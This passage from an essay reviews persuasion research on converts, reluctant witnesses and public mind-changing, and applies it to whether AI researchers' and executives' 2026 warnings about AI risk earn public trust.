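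Viewers could also have found Lynas surprising in every version, since people don't expect an environmental writer to defend GM crops. Comparing the videos would then miss any trust he earned by defending them. The clips, as Lyons and colleagues describe them, also covered his beliefs and not what he had lost by changing them. Viewers who didn't know that his old allies felt betrayed had little reason to think the change had hurt him, so the experiment was a weak test of whether costly signals earn trust.

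### Hearing both sides

The conversion videos were two-sided messages, which state the opposing case, usually in order to answer it. Lyons and colleagues cite several reviews that found that messages that raise and rebut objections make arguments seem stronger, leave people with fewer counterarguments and persuade more than one-sided messages do.

The two-sided form of the conversion videos could explain the result on its own. Viewers of the plain video hear that GM crops need less insecticide, but nothing about the worry that they need more chemicals. In the conversion videos, Lynas names the worry and explains why he thinks it is wrong. A speaker who had always supported GM crops could do the same by saying "many people believe" instead of "I used to believe". In the press release, Lyons credits the two-sided form, in which Lynas presents old beliefs and then refutes them.

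The experiment should have included a fourth video, in which Lynas raised and answered the same objections without saying he had ever shared them. If viewers had rated his arguments as highly as in the conversion videos, the conversion would have added nothing. A lifelong critic of AI could then get the same benefit by stating the best case for the technology and answering it. A convert may still find this easier, because he can describe the opposing case as someone who once believed it, and listeners who still believe it may feel less attacked.

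Some evidence suggests that a change of mind matters in itself. Reich and Tormala (2013), in *When Contradictions Foster Persuasion*, found that speakers who contradicted an opinion they had stated earlier could be more persuasive than speakers who had not. Reich's doctoral thesis, *The upside of evaluative inconsistency* (2014), which includes this research, adds that they could even be more persuasive than speakers who had given the same opinion several times. Reich found the effect with medical decisions, university policies and real consumer choices.

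In these experiments, people tried to work out why the speaker had changed his mind. When he gave strong arguments, they inferred that he had thought more about the question or gathered new information, and this made him more persuasive. When his arguments were weak, they explained the change less charitably, and the advantage shrank or reversed. It also depended on two other conditions:

- The same person had to express both opinions. If one person gave the first and someone else gave the second, contradiction brought no advantage. Hearing two conflicting opinions was therefore not enough, although two people who disagree are not the same as one speaker who raises an objection and answers it.
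- The audience had to trust the speaker already. People who did not trust him gave him no credit for changing his mind.

This means that readers must already trust a convert for his change of mind to make him more persuasive, and that the change need not increase their trust. A reader who respects Hinton may take his change of mind as a sign that he has learned something new, while one who distrusts computer scientists may take it as confusion or attention-seeking. The first reader will be more persuaded but may not trust Hinton any more than before.

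Lyons and colleagues tested for the same inference by asking whether Lynas had gathered new information before giving his "final opinion", how thoughtful he was, and whether others had manipulated him. The conversion videos did not reliably change the answers. However, the three questions did not form a very consistent measure, and the phrase "final opinion" implies an earlier one, so it may have suggested a change of mind even to people who saw the plain video.

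### When trust reduces scrutiny

While surprise may make people think harder, trust may make them think less, because someone who believes that a speaker is honest can accept what he says without checking it. Priester and Petty (1995), in *Source Attributions and Persuasion*, tested whether honesty has this effect. They first found that people associated accurate messages with honesty more than with any other characteristic they considered. In three experiments, they then varied how honest a speaker seemed, either by describing his past conduct or by having him take an expected or unexpected position.

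The results depended on the listeners' need for cognition, meaning how much they enjoyed thinking. Those who enjoyed it examined the arguments regardless of who the speaker was. Those who enjoyed it less paid less attention to the quality of the arguments when they thought the speaker was honest. In the third experiment, a speaker who went against his own interest gained trust, and the listeners who enjoyed thinking less examined his arguments less than those of a speaker who said what they expected.

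This fits the view that speaking against expectation earns trust, but not the view that surprise draws attention to the arguments. It also means that reluctant testimony can mislead listeners. When a speaker seems to be harming himself, they can miss faults in a weak argument that they would have noticed if someone with an obvious motive had made it.

### Going against oneself and going against one's group

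Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2001), in *Individual Versus Group Interest Violation*, tried to explain why surprise increased scrutiny in some experiments and reduced it in others. They argued that research on unexpected positions had used only speakers who went against their personal interest. Listeners could easily attribute such a position to the speaker's honesty, so they had no need to think further. A speaker who went against his own group's interest would be harder to explain, because he might be either fair-minded or disloyal.

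In their first experiment, 66 White students at Ohio State University read the opening of an essay about a scholarship at another university. The writer, Bill Johnston, was a Black student whose parents had not attended his university. Some participants learned that Bill was a finalist for the only scholarship and that he recommended either himself or another finalist. Others learned that the scholarships would go to a single group and that he recommended either minority students or the children of alumni. The opening gave his position but none of his reasons.

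On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated Bill's trustworthiness at 1.86 when he recommended another finalist and 0.83 when he recommended himself. Going against his group did not make him seem more trustworthy. His rating was 0.87 when he favoured the children of alumni and 1.36 when he favoured minority students, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance. Yet surprise rose in both cases, from 0.49 to 2.13 when he recommended another finalist and from −1.26 to 1.56 when he went against his group.

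Participants also explained in their own words why Bill had made his recommendation. When he supported another finalist, 39 per cent called him selfless or something similar, but nobody mentioned selfishness or selflessness when the scholarships were for a group. Another 48 people read about either a Black student whose parents were not alumni or a White student whose parents were. The writer again surprised people by favouring the other group, but they trusted him no more for it (1.42 against 1.38).

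In a second experiment, Petty and colleagues tested whether readers scrutinise a message more when its author goes against a group. They gave 288 White students an article arguing that either minority students or the children of alumni should get free tuition in return for working for the university. The author either belonged to the group he favoured or did not. Half the participants read strong arguments, for example that the savings would help the university recruit outstanding professors. The others read weak ones, for example that the money could buy paint and shrubbery.

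When the author favoured his own group, the strength of his arguments made almost no difference. Support for the programme averaged 5.04 on a nine-point scale after strong arguments and 4.83 after weak ones. When he favoured the other group, participants scrutinised his arguments more, and the averages were 5.94 and 4.65. Almost all of the extra scrutiny came from participants who did not particularly enjoy thinking.

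| Participants | Author's position | Support after strong arguments | Support after weak arguments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoy thinking | Expected | 5.08 | 4.32 | 0.76 |
| Enjoy thinking | Unexpected | 5.80 | 4.84 | 0.96 |
| Enjoy thinking less | Expected | 5.00 | 5.35 | −0.35 |
| Enjoy thinking less | Unexpected | 6.07 | 4.45 | 1.62 |

In this second group, authors who were surprising gained about a point if their arguments were strong and lost nearly a point if their arguments were weak. Reich and Tormala found a similar pattern with speakers who contradicted themselves.

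Petty and colleagues' experiment also gives a reason to doubt how Lyons and colleagues interpret their result. They take the higher ratings of Lynas's arguments as a sign that viewers had thought more carefully. In the experiment, however, when the position was unexpected, participants who enjoyed thinking rated the arguments about a point higher without examining them more closely. The other participants examined the arguments much more closely, but their average rating hardly changed. Viewers of the conversion videos may therefore have thought the arguments were better without examining them more closely. Lyons and colleagues used only one set of arguments, so they could not check this.

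Other studies have also found that surprise makes inattentive people think. Maheswaran and Chaiken (1991), in *Promoting systematic processing in low-motivation settings*, found that people who considered their task important thought carefully whether or not the message clashed with their expectations, while those who considered it unimportant did so only when it did. *Multiple Source Characteristics and Persuasion* reports two experiments in which people examined a message more closely when its source had an unexpected combination of traits. For instance, they might read an article more carefully if they thought its author was expert but dishonest.

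Wood's finding that people remembered fewer of Jim's arguments when he surprised them seems to count against this view. But memory is an imperfect measure of scrutiny, since a reader can remember a weak argument without noticing that it is weak, or judge one carefully and then forget it. Jim also doesn't fit neatly into the distinction that Petty and colleagues draw, because he went against his earlier opinions, as a convert does, rather than against his own interest or that of a group.

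### A researcher's warning and an executive's warning

A deep-learning researcher who warns about AI goes against the interest of his field, which gains funding and prestige when people think its work is useful and safe. The findings of Petty and colleagues suggest that his warning would surprise people and lead them to examine what he says, but would not make them trust him more. Whether he persuaded them would then depend on his arguments. He would probably persuade more people than a lifelong critic if both explained step by step how a system could come to act against the people who run it, but he might persuade fewer if both said only that they had a bad feeling about the future.

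An executive who warns that his company's product is dangerous appears to act against his own interest. If listeners see it that way, they will probably trust him more and examine his arguments less, so he could persuade them with a vague warning that they would not accept from the researcher. If they suspect that the warning benefits him, he will probably gain no trust, and they will have reason to examine it as closely as an advertisement.

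Real speakers are harder to classify. An executive who says that AI in general is dangerous speaks against his industry more than against himself, while researchers and departing employees may speak against both their colleagues and themselves. Petty and colleagues did not study speakers who do both, nor did they compare the two kinds of surprise within a single experiment on scrutiny.

Their participants also had nothing at stake, because the researchers excluded minority students and children of alumni from the analysis. Members of a group that the speaker goes against may react differently. Petty and colleagues also point out that people aren't surprised when they expect a speaker to go against a group, so familiar warnings should attract less scrutiny.

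Professional audiences should respond less to either kind of speaker. A regulator whose job is to assess evidence will examine a warning whoever gives it, as the participants who enjoyed thinking did. The speaker's identity should matter most to people who see the warning while scrolling through the news and would otherwise pay it little attention.

### The experiments in which converts gained trust

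Two older studies conflict with the claim that converts gain no credibility. In *The maverick effect*, Dutton (1973) studied speakers who had abandoned a comfortable position for a new one. As Lyons and colleagues describe the results, people trusted these mavericks, who seemed to put principle before reward, more than speakers who gave their organisation's official line, and changed their opinions more after hearing the mavericks.

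Levine and Valle tried four versions of the former alcoholic's message, and he did better than the lifelong teetotaller with all of them. People preferred both the speaker and his message, so the results support both views. There is no way to tell whether people liked the message because they trusted the speaker or trusted the speaker because they liked the message. Ratings were higher still when the former alcoholic's message was personal rather than impersonal.

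Two-sidedness cannot easily explain Levine and Valle's results. The convert did better even when his text was identical to the teetotaller's, so he could not have gained by answering more objections. But Lyons and colleagues found a benefit when the texts differed. A conversion message could persuade partly through the speaker's history and partly through the objections it answers.

Much of the disagreement about trust probably comes from whom the studies compared converts with. Dutton's speakers who repeated an official line were as open to suspicion as Levine and Valle's teetotaller, so a convert could do better just by avoiding that suspicion. Viewers of the plain Lynas video had no particular reason to distrust him. His credibility averaged 4.65 out of 7 across the three videos, so it had room to rise, but there was little suspicion for a conversion to remove.

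Visible sacrifice may explain some of the rest. Dutton's mavericks, who had given up a career, and Bill Johnston, who gave up his chance of a scholarship, both gained trust. Lynas, who told viewers about a change of belief, gained little trust. So did Bill, who lost nothing obvious when he recommended that scholarships go to another group, because his essay did not say he was hoping for one himself. If this pattern is real, people trust a speaker for what he gives up, and when he changes his mind without any apparent loss, they consider his reasons instead. But the pattern comes from a handful of experiments that differed in many other ways, and nobody has yet varied sacrifice and change of mind separately for the same speaker.

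The direction of the change may also matter. Lynas went from fearing a technology to supporting it, and Lyons and colleagues caution that moving from support to opposition might work differently. The deep-learning pioneers moved in that second direction, so they more closely resemble Levine and Valle's former alcoholics, who gained credibility when they warned against something they had once embraced. Hinton, like them, has both a changed outlook and long first-hand experience, so audiences may respond to him in the same way, whichever of the two made the former alcoholics more credible.

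## The view that reversal and disloyalty cost trust

In Levine and Valle's study, a former alcoholic did better than a lifelong teetotaller, but someone who wants advice on drinking could also ask a person with no stake in the question. If listeners trust that person more than the former alcoholic, the convert's history has reduced their trust in him.

### Reluctant witnesses and neutral ones

Scholars of argument have long praised reluctant testimony, and politicians use it. In the first presidential debate of 1996, Bill Clinton attacked Bob Dole's proposed tax cut by citing 500 economists and Senator Al D'Amato, the co-chairman of Dole's campaign. D'Amato had said that the plan would mean cutting Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. He also chaired the Senate committee that was investigating the Clintons' property dealings, so viewers had little reason to suspect him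 of trying to help Clinton.

*The Credibility of Reluctant Testimony* (Arnold and McCroskey, 1967) reported two studies in which people found reluctant sources more credible than biased ones, but less credible than unbiased ones. These results suggest that the economists would have helped Clinton more than D'Amato did, if viewers thought the economists were neutral.

Benoit and Kennedy (1999), in *On Reluctant Testimony*, ran a new experiment because they thought the earlier research had a design flaw. Reluctant and neutral sources are hard to compare fairly because a speaker is reluctant only in relation to what he says. If researchers keep the speaker and change his position, participants read different claims and may prefer one regardless of who makes it. If researchers keep the claim and change the speaker, the speakers may differ in expertise or likeability as well as in their interests.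 Either problem could make reluctant sources look worse than neutral ones even when reluctance itself does no harm.

In the corrected experiment, Benoit and Kennedy found that reluctant and objective sources both persuaded people more than biased sources did, with no significant difference between the two. Participants trusted the biased sources less and had more unfavourable and fewer favourable thoughts about what they said. There may still be a small difference between reluctant and objective sources, since failing to find one doesn't prove that they are equal. But neither pair of researchers found the advantage over neutral witnesses that the praise of reluctant testimony suggests, and neither did Wood when she compared Jim with a speaker whose background her students did not know.

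Under probability theory, a reluctant insider sometimes deserves more belief than a neutral observer, but listeners may not reason that far. They may only look for a reason to doubt the speaker and, if they find none, believe him as much as they would a neutral observer. Or they may suspect a motive they can't see. A campaign chairman who contradicts his candidate could be telling the truth, but he could also be acting on a quarrel with the candidate.

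The advice to prefer a reluctant witness therefore applies mainly when the alternative is a biased one. An advocate who can find a neutral expert has little reason to keep looking for a defector. Reluctant witnesses are more useful in disputes where each side thinks every supposedly neutral expert favors the other, because the opponent's own campaign chairman is hard to dismiss that way.

### The waffle phenomenon

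Converts have been inconsistent, unlike people who speak against their own interest without changing their minds. There is a good deal of evidence that people dislike inconsistency.

Allgeier and colleagues (1979) showed introductory psychology students a stranger's answers to a survey on two occasions. Half the students saw some of the answers change, and half saw them stay the same. According to Fritz, in *Understanding the Dangers of Mind Changes in Political Leadership*, students thought the stranger whose answers had changed was weaker, less well adjusted, more indecisive, more insecure and less reliable, and would make a worse leader. The researchers called this the waffle phenomenon. Gooch (2022), in *Candidate repositioning, valence, and backfire*, traces the term to attacks on Jimmy Carter, of whom Gerald Ford said in 1976, "He wanders, he wavers, he waffles and he wiggles."

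The stranger gave no reasons for his new answers and was not trying to persuade anyone. The students could judge him only by his inconsistency, so the experiment shows what they thought of him, not whether they would have believed him. Carlson and Dolan found in 1985 that people also rated inconsistent political candidates lower, whatever their party. Tomz surveyed more than 1,000 Americans in 2007 and found that they might withdraw support from leaders who threatened another country and then did not follow through.

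### Politicians who switch

Doherty, Dowling and Miller (2016), in *When is Changing Policy Positions Costly for Politicians?*, asked people to judge Mark Jones, a fictional state representative running for Congress. In the first experiment, some participants learned that Jones had changed his position on abortion a year earlier, others learned that he had changed it 20 years earlier, and others learned of no change. They said how likely they were to vote for him, how well he was doing his job, how they felt about him as a person, and whether he was honest enough for Congress and would handle hard decisions well. A second experiment added changes of position on nuclear power, the retirement age and sending troops to fight Islamic State.

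The penalty for switching varied by issue and was smaller when the switch was less recent. Voters who agreed with Jones's new position on abortion did not clearly forgive him more than those who disagreed, although Doherty and colleagues point out that two opposite effects could have cancelled each other out. Most voters still preferred a politician who had switched to their side to one who had stayed on the other. This preference was clear for abortion and Islamic State, borderline for nuclear power, and not reliable for the retirement age.

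A politician who switches therefore wins some voters and loses others, and both groups mark him down for switching. Suppose voters rate a politician 2.5 points higher when he agrees with them than when he disagrees, and every voter deducts half a point for the switch itself. Jones then gains 2 points with each voter whose side he joins and loses 3 with each voter whose side he leaves. If the public is evenly divided, his average rating falls by half a point, and he breaks even only if 60% prefer his new position. These figures are invented, but Doherty and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from real data. They estimated that switching on abortion before an evenly divided public would lower a politician's rating by 0.229 units on their scale. They estimated no loss if 40% strongly supported his new position, 40% opposed it only somewhat and the rest did not care.

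Some of Jones's switches went against the ideology that his other positions suggested. If surprise earned trust, these switches should have helped him, but Doherty and colleagues found no sign that people rewarded or punished him for them. Sigelman and Sigelman found in 1986 that acting out of character could make a fictional president look more flexible and open-minded, which does not necessarily mean that people would believe him.

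The experiments probably make switching look worse than it usually is. Participants learned of the change just after reading an opponent's attack on Jones's positions and capacity to lead, and nobody told them why he had changed. But in *Candidate repositioning, valence, and backfire*, Gooch reports that criticizing a politician for switching can backfire on average across all respondents. His summary of the research, LSE's *While the public punishes politicians who flip flop* (2022), suggests that criticism from unelected critics, such as journalists, may soften the penalty.

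Gooch also found that people considered the politician a liberal before he switched and a moderate afterward. An audience may likewise come to see a convert as just another supporter of his new cause.

### Breaking a moral commitment

*Hypocritical flip-flop, or courageous evolution?* (Kreps, Laurin and Merritt, 2017) examines leaders who gave a moral reason for a position they later changed. *Political and business leaders who change their moral stance* (Fradera, 2018) describes one of the paper's 15 studies, in which nearly 800 people read about a member of Congress who took a position on the death penalty or same-sex marriage. Some read a practical argument for the position, such as the cost of changing government systems, and others read that the position was a matter of justice. All of them rated the politician, learned that he or she had changed sides, read the new reasons, and rated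 the politician again.

People judged politicians who changed their position to be more hypocritical, less effective and less worthy of support if they had first defended the old position on moral grounds. They did not think these politicians any braver. Those who agreed with the new position thought them only slightly less hypocritical than others did. Business leaders fared no better than politicians.

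Across the 15 studies the effect was modest. Fritz quotes the counts:

| Judgement of leaders whose original position was moral | Studies in the predicted direction | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| More hypocritical | 15 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Less effective | 14 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| Less worthy of support | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The effect on perceived effectiveness, shown in the middle row, is probably real but small enough for a single study to miss. If the moral argument made no difference, each study would be equally likely to point either way, and at least 14 of 15 would point in the predicted direction only about once in 2,000 attempts.

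These leaders did worse than others who changed sides from a practical position. The studies are therefore good evidence that breaking a moral commitment hurts a leader more than revising a practical one, but weaker evidence about whether a leader should change his mind at all. According to Kreps, quoted in Neuroscience News' *Mind Changing Can Be Risky*, taking a moral stance improves a leader's image at first. A moral argument works rather like a promise, in that people think better of someone for making it and worse of him for breaking it.

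Abandoning a commitment is often disloyal to people as well. Fradera notes that someone who drops a key belief may fall out with friends and family while enemies use the change against him. The participants mostly saw a hypocrite, although the view that speaking against expectation earns trust would predict that outsiders might admire him for accepting these consequences. One exception was a leader who had changed after a transformative event, such as spending time with a prisoner on death row. People still called him hypocritical, but they also called him more courageous.

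Surprise itself can reduce trust. Kellogg Insight's *Surprising role of surprise in hypocrisy* describes research by Teeny in which people who had expressed more certainty about a position surprised others more when they contradicted it, and seemed more hypocritical. By this logic, a researcher who had insisted for years that AI could never hurt anyone would lose more trust by warning about it than one who had built it without saying much about safety. The view that surprise makes a warning more persuasive predicts the opposite, since the first researcher's warning would also be more surprising. Both views may be right about different kinds of surprise. When someone speaks against his interests, listeners wonder why, and the facts are a natural explanation, but when he contradicts what he said last year, they wonder whether he was sincere then or is sincere now.

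### Scientists who admit mistakes

If people disliked every change of position, scientists who withdrew a finding would suffer for it. The evidence mostly points the other way.

*Scientists’ Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right* (Ebersole, Axt and Nosek, 2016) asked 4,786 American adults about a "Researcher X" who had published an interesting result. Participants rated his ability, his ethics and the likelihood that the result was true, then rated all three again after reading about various later events. The table shows how much each rating changed from the first, in standard deviations.

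| What happened next | Ability | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Another researcher repeated the study and got the same result | +0.27 | +0.28 |
| X failed to repeat his own result and published the failure | +0.26 | +0.44 |
| X failed to repeat his own result and dismissed the failure | −0.34 | −0.29 |
| X moved on to other questions without checking | −0.50 | −0.40 |

When X published his own failure to repeat his study, people's opinion of his ability rose as much as when another researcher confirmed the result, and their opinion of his ethics rose more. They trusted him more even though they had less faith in the result. Both ratings also rose when someone else failed to repeat his study and he agreed that he might have been wrong, so people were not just rewarding him for the extra work. A smaller group of 313 psychology researchers answered much as the public did.

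Researcher X had no name, rivals or funding, and the question invited people to say how science ought to work. Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer (2021), in *No harm in being self-corrective*, found a similar result in two studies with 702 participants. Participants rated researchers as more trustworthy and credible when they criticised their own work and planned to reform it. But in the second study, most of the difference came from low ratings of researchers who offered no self-criticism. As with reluctant witnesses, those who admitted a fault may mainly have avoided the lower ratings given to those who did not.

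Adam Fetterman and his colleagues ran five more experiments with 2,420 participants. In the first two, people read a news article about a professor whose finding an independent scientist had failed to replicate. Depending on the version, the professor said that he seemed to have been wrong given the evidence, that he still believed in the effect, or that he had no comment. People rated him higher on expertise, integrity and benevolence when he admitted his mistake. His admission did not reliably raise their trust in science as a whole.

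### Why scientists gain where politicians lose

The speaker's job can explain at most part of why people judge the same change of mind differently. People expect scientists to follow evidence and politicians to follow votes, so they are more likely to see a politician's change of mind as opportunism. But Kreps and colleagues found the same penalty for business leaders, and Allgeier's stranger had no job. Fetterman and colleagues also cite research in which people, whatever their own politics, thought better of politicians who admitted being wrong than of those who refused.

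Much of the contradiction comes from the choice of comparison. The Jones study compared its fictional representative with a version of himself who had never changed position, while Fetterman's compared a professor with others who were just as wrong and would not admit it. Jones might have done much better against a rival who clung to a position that events had plainly refuted, and a scientist who withdrew a finding might have looked less impressive beside one whose findings had always held up. The choice of comparison cannot explain all of Researcher X's gains, because his ratings were higher than those people gave before they knew of any failure.

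How people react to a reversal also depends on its subject. Scientists withdraw claims about facts, and new facts are an accepted reason to do so. In a 2007 study of 23 democracies over 40 years, Tavits concluded that voters minded when parties shifted on questions of principle but not on practical questions such as the economy. Kreps and colleagues found the same contrast when they kept the issue and the politician the same and changed only the leader's argument, which is stronger evidence. These findings suggest that a convert who says he misjudged how fast AI would improve should be received better than one who says he used to think building it was right and now thinks it is wrong.

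Listeners also consider why someone changed position. Fetterman's professor had an obvious reason, since another scientist had tested his claim and it had failed. For a politician, the obvious reason is often political advantage. Kirsten Gillibrand had a perfect rating from the National Rifle Association, the American gun lobby, when she represented a House district. Within about a year of her appointment to the Senate in 2009, she had an F. Fritz observes that sincerity is hard to judge when a politician stands to gain from the change. If a voter would have expected Gillibrand to switch whether or not she had found new reasons, the voter should learn little about guns from the switch.

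Explaining a reversal helps in some experiments. Levendusky and Horowitz found that a fictional president lost much less support for backing down from a threat when he explained why this was in the national interest, though they also made clear to participants that he was right. Robison found that explanations often reduced the damage from switching positions. Kreps and colleagues found that explanations did little to reduce charges of hypocrisy when the original position was moral. In SPSP's *Which of the following two people is more of a hypocrite?*, Teeny advises describing the arguments that changed one's mind, because this makes the contradiction less surprising.

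Fritz thinks the experiments on moral changes leave out most of what people use to tell a sincere convert from a false one. Participants read a few typed sentences and could not see the leader's face, hear his voice or watch what he did over the following years. The objection is fair, but it doesn't show that fuller information would help converts in general, because it might help the sincere ones and expose the rest. Many people also hear about a convert only from a headline, which gives them even less information than the participants had.

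### More honest but less competent

A convert admits that he used to be wrong about the subject on which he now wants to be believed. This may suggest that he is honest, but it also suggests that his judgement is poor, so even a listener who is sure he is sincere has a reason to doubt him.

Hendriks and colleagues (2016) found that when a scientist who wrote a blog admitted an error, readers thought him less expert but gave him more credit for integrity. Their series of studies varied whether the blogger or another expert raised a criticism, according to *Rainer Bromme on trust in science*, a set of notes on a talk. In *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015) also mention several studies from the 1970s in which being wrong in public could damage a person's reputation.

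An invented example shows how the gain and the loss can cancel. A listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a product is dangerous, and a researcher warns him that it is. The listener believes there is a 70% chance that the researcher says what he thinks, and a 30% chance that he would warn people whatever he thought. He also believes that the researcher judges products correctly 80% of the time. The chance of a warning is then:

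- if the product is dangerous, 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 = 0.86
- if the product is safe, 0.70 × 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.44

The likelihood ratio is 0.86 divided by 0.44, or about 1.95. The warning therefore raises the listener's estimate from 20% to 33%. Suppose the researcher adds that he used to call such products safe and was mistaken. The listener becomes 90% sure that he says what he thinks, but has less confidence in his judgement. The effect of the warning then depends on how much confidence in his judgement the listener has lost.

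| | Says what he thinks | Judges correctly | Likelihood ratio | Probability of danger after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No admission | 70% | 80% | 1.95 | 33% |
| Admission, small loss of confidence | 90% | 75% | 2.38 | 37% |
| Admission, moderate loss | 90% | 70% | 1.97 | 33% |
| Admission, large loss | 90% | 60% | 1.39 | 26% |

In the third row, the listener trusts the researcher's honesty much more but believes the warning no more than before. An experimenter who measured only credibility, as the average of honesty and expertise, might also conclude that nothing had changed.

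Speakers whom people already trust do worst when an admission makes them seem more honest but weaker in judgement. If the listener had been 95% sure of the researcher's honesty from the start, the warning alone would have raised his estimate to 46%. With an admission that made him certain of the researcher's honesty but cut his confidence in the researcher's judgement from 80% to 70%, his estimate would have been 37%. A distrusted speaker, such as the criminal who wanted stricter courts, has more to gain from seeming honest.

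However, Reich and Tormala found that trusted speakers with strong arguments were more persuasive when they contradicted themselves, because the change made their judgement look better. This may also be why Researcher X's perceived ability rose. An old mistake counts against a speaker's judgement only if he should have known better at the time.

If a doctor has prescribed a drug for years and stops when a new trial shows that it causes heart attacks, her patients have no reason to doubt her judgement. If the trial had appeared ten years earlier and she had ignored it, they would have reason to suspect that she is ignoring other evidence now. Similarly, a computer scientist who turns against his field keeps most of his reputation for judgement if listeners think that nobody could have foreseen the danger. If they remember that critics described it decades ago, they may decide that he is honest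 but that they should have listened to the critics.

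## The view that executives' warnings serve their own interests

An executive who has warned about AI for years avoids one problem that converts face, which is having to admit they used to be wrong. But listeners may doubt that the warning goes against his interests. If it attracts investors or leads to laws that help his company, he benefits from it and has not earned the extra trust that people give to someone who warns against their own interest.

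In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said that America's most advanced models were dangerous enough to need regulation and independent testing. The Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) that both companies had something to gain, because they hoped to sell shares to the public, had political goals before the midterm elections, and wanted to set the terms of their own safety rules.

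Critics have offered three more specific explanations: warnings of danger advertise a product's power, warnings about distant dangers distract from present harms, and warnings help justify rules that favour large companies. People often treat these as a single claim, but different evidence counts for and against each.

### Danger as an advertisement

In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) argues that customers will assume a technology capable of ending civilisation can also answer their work emails. Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, thinks AI companies have to present their products as the most powerful in history to justify what investors have paid. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, wrote that his warning was not a marketing stunt. Serazio replies that a risk can be real and still help to sell shares. He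 considers the warnings part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not".

Other critics do see an intention. In The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, the columnist Parmy Olson recalls that OpenAI held back an early language model, GPT-2, in 2019 because it was supposedly too dangerous. OpenAI later released it, and the main result was more curiosity about what the company was building. In On my Om's *The Myth, the Mythos and the Man* (2026), the technology writer Om Malik objects to the name of Anthropic's Mythos model. He explains that people in ancient Greece accepted a mythos as a story without checking it, and he thinks Anthropic wants the same treatment.

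The best-known accusation came from Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's competitor OpenAI. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was too good at finding security flaws for general release, and gave access to only 11 organisations, including Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. Altman called this "fear-based marketing". He compared Anthropic to someone who builds a bomb, says he is about to drop it on you, and offers to sell you a shelter for $100 million if he picks you as a customer. According to HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe*, he also conceded that some safety concerns were legitimate and that companies would have to release very dangerous models differently.

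Altman knows how AI companies win customers, but he had a reason to belittle a rival's new product even if Anthropic's fears were entirely sincere. Listeners should therefore discount his accusation for self-interest, just as he wants them to discount Anthropic's warning. Five months later, he was giving similar warnings himself.

An essay by Amodei offers some evidence that a warning can work as an advertisement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called in November 2026 for slower development and announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model. He also mentioned that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own for security reasons, and that its AI model Claude had sped up the work. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), this remark attracted attention, and shares in Salesforce, Adobe, Workday and other software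 companies fell during the day. Some investors had apparently read an essay about safety as news that Claude could replace other companies' products. However, they were reacting to the remark about Claude's usefulness, which Amodei could have made without mentioning any danger.

Another difficulty comes from Serazio's own study of more than 70 television commercials for AI, in which he found themes such as efficiency and the empowerment of entrepreneurs. If fear sold AI to ordinary customers, companies would presumably use it in the advertisements they pay for. Fear may still work on investors and large firms, who care more about a model's power, while households want to hear that it is harmless. The idea that warnings are advertising also explains some warnings better than others. A bank might pay for a model that can find unknown flaws in operating systems, as Mythos is claimed to do, but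 a warning about human extinction doesn't describe anything a customer would want to buy.

### Danger as a distraction

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk was again pushing aside present dangers, such as military AI, which already helps to kill people. In her view, AI companies are more comfortable discussing unproven threats than mass surveillance, uncontrolled hacking incidents or data centres' effects on the environment.

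Critics of AI hype made this complaint long before the warnings of 2026. The newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 objected to press coverage of a government-commissioned report on extinction because the coverage drew attention away from "the actual harms being done in the name of 'AI'". Butterick (2026) argues in *Big AI to humanity* that science-fiction scenarios give people an outlet for their fear but show them no realistic change in policy. He represents the plaintiffs in eight AI copyright cases, so he has his own interest in keeping attention on present harms.

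This view includes the claims that talk of extinction makes people care less about present harms and that executives talk about extinction for that purpose. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the first claim in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*. In three experiments with 10,800 participants, headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. This is good evidence about readers, but weaker evidence about newspapers and legislatures, which have limited space and time and might drop one subject to take up another.

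The claim about motive does not fit some warnings well. Olson observed in April that executives had largely moved from warning about extinction to warning about cyberattacks and unemployment. Amodei had predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. That is a present or nearly present harm, and a company that wanted people to overlook it would not have its chief executive announce it. A narrower and more plausible version of the claim is that executives may prefer to discuss harms that make AI look powerful, such as mass unemployment, over harms that make their companies look careless or greedy, such as a breach or a copyright suit.

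### Danger as a reason for favourable rules

Regulatory capture occurs when companies get regulators or legislators to serve the industry's interests instead of the public's. It can happen through strict rules as well as weak ones. Suppose a law requires every AI developer to spend $20 million a year on tests and audits. A company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of it, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million would spend 20% and might close. The large company could therefore benefit from supporting the law.

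In *The Resurgent Doomers*, the broadcaster Erick Erickson applies this argument to Anthropic. He contends that the company was spending heavily as it approached its stock market listing, and wanted Washington to stop its competitors from advancing before Meta's open models, which anyone can download and run, caught up. *AI Doomers Don't Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It*, from the partisan newsletter Dossier, makes a similar accusation, but grants that most of the people who give these warnings sincerely believe them. It claims that they are just as sincere in believing that they are the right people to be in charge.

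In *AI Guardrails Aren't Just About Safety. They're About Who Gets to Decide*, Goble (2026) reports that the investor Michael Burry called the warnings "hype and puffery" and asked why companies in a race would want the government to regulate them. She suggests that a more useful test is to look at the proposed rules and see who could afford to follow them.

Amodei's proposals partly fit this view. They would cover only companies that develop models at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt, but a developer of open models that had nearly caught up would not. Officials could block companies, including Anthropic, from training or releasing models. States could pass stricter laws in many areas, and companies would remain liable for damage their negligence caused, even if they had followed the rules. A company that wanted only protection from competitors would have little reason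 to ask for those last two provisions.

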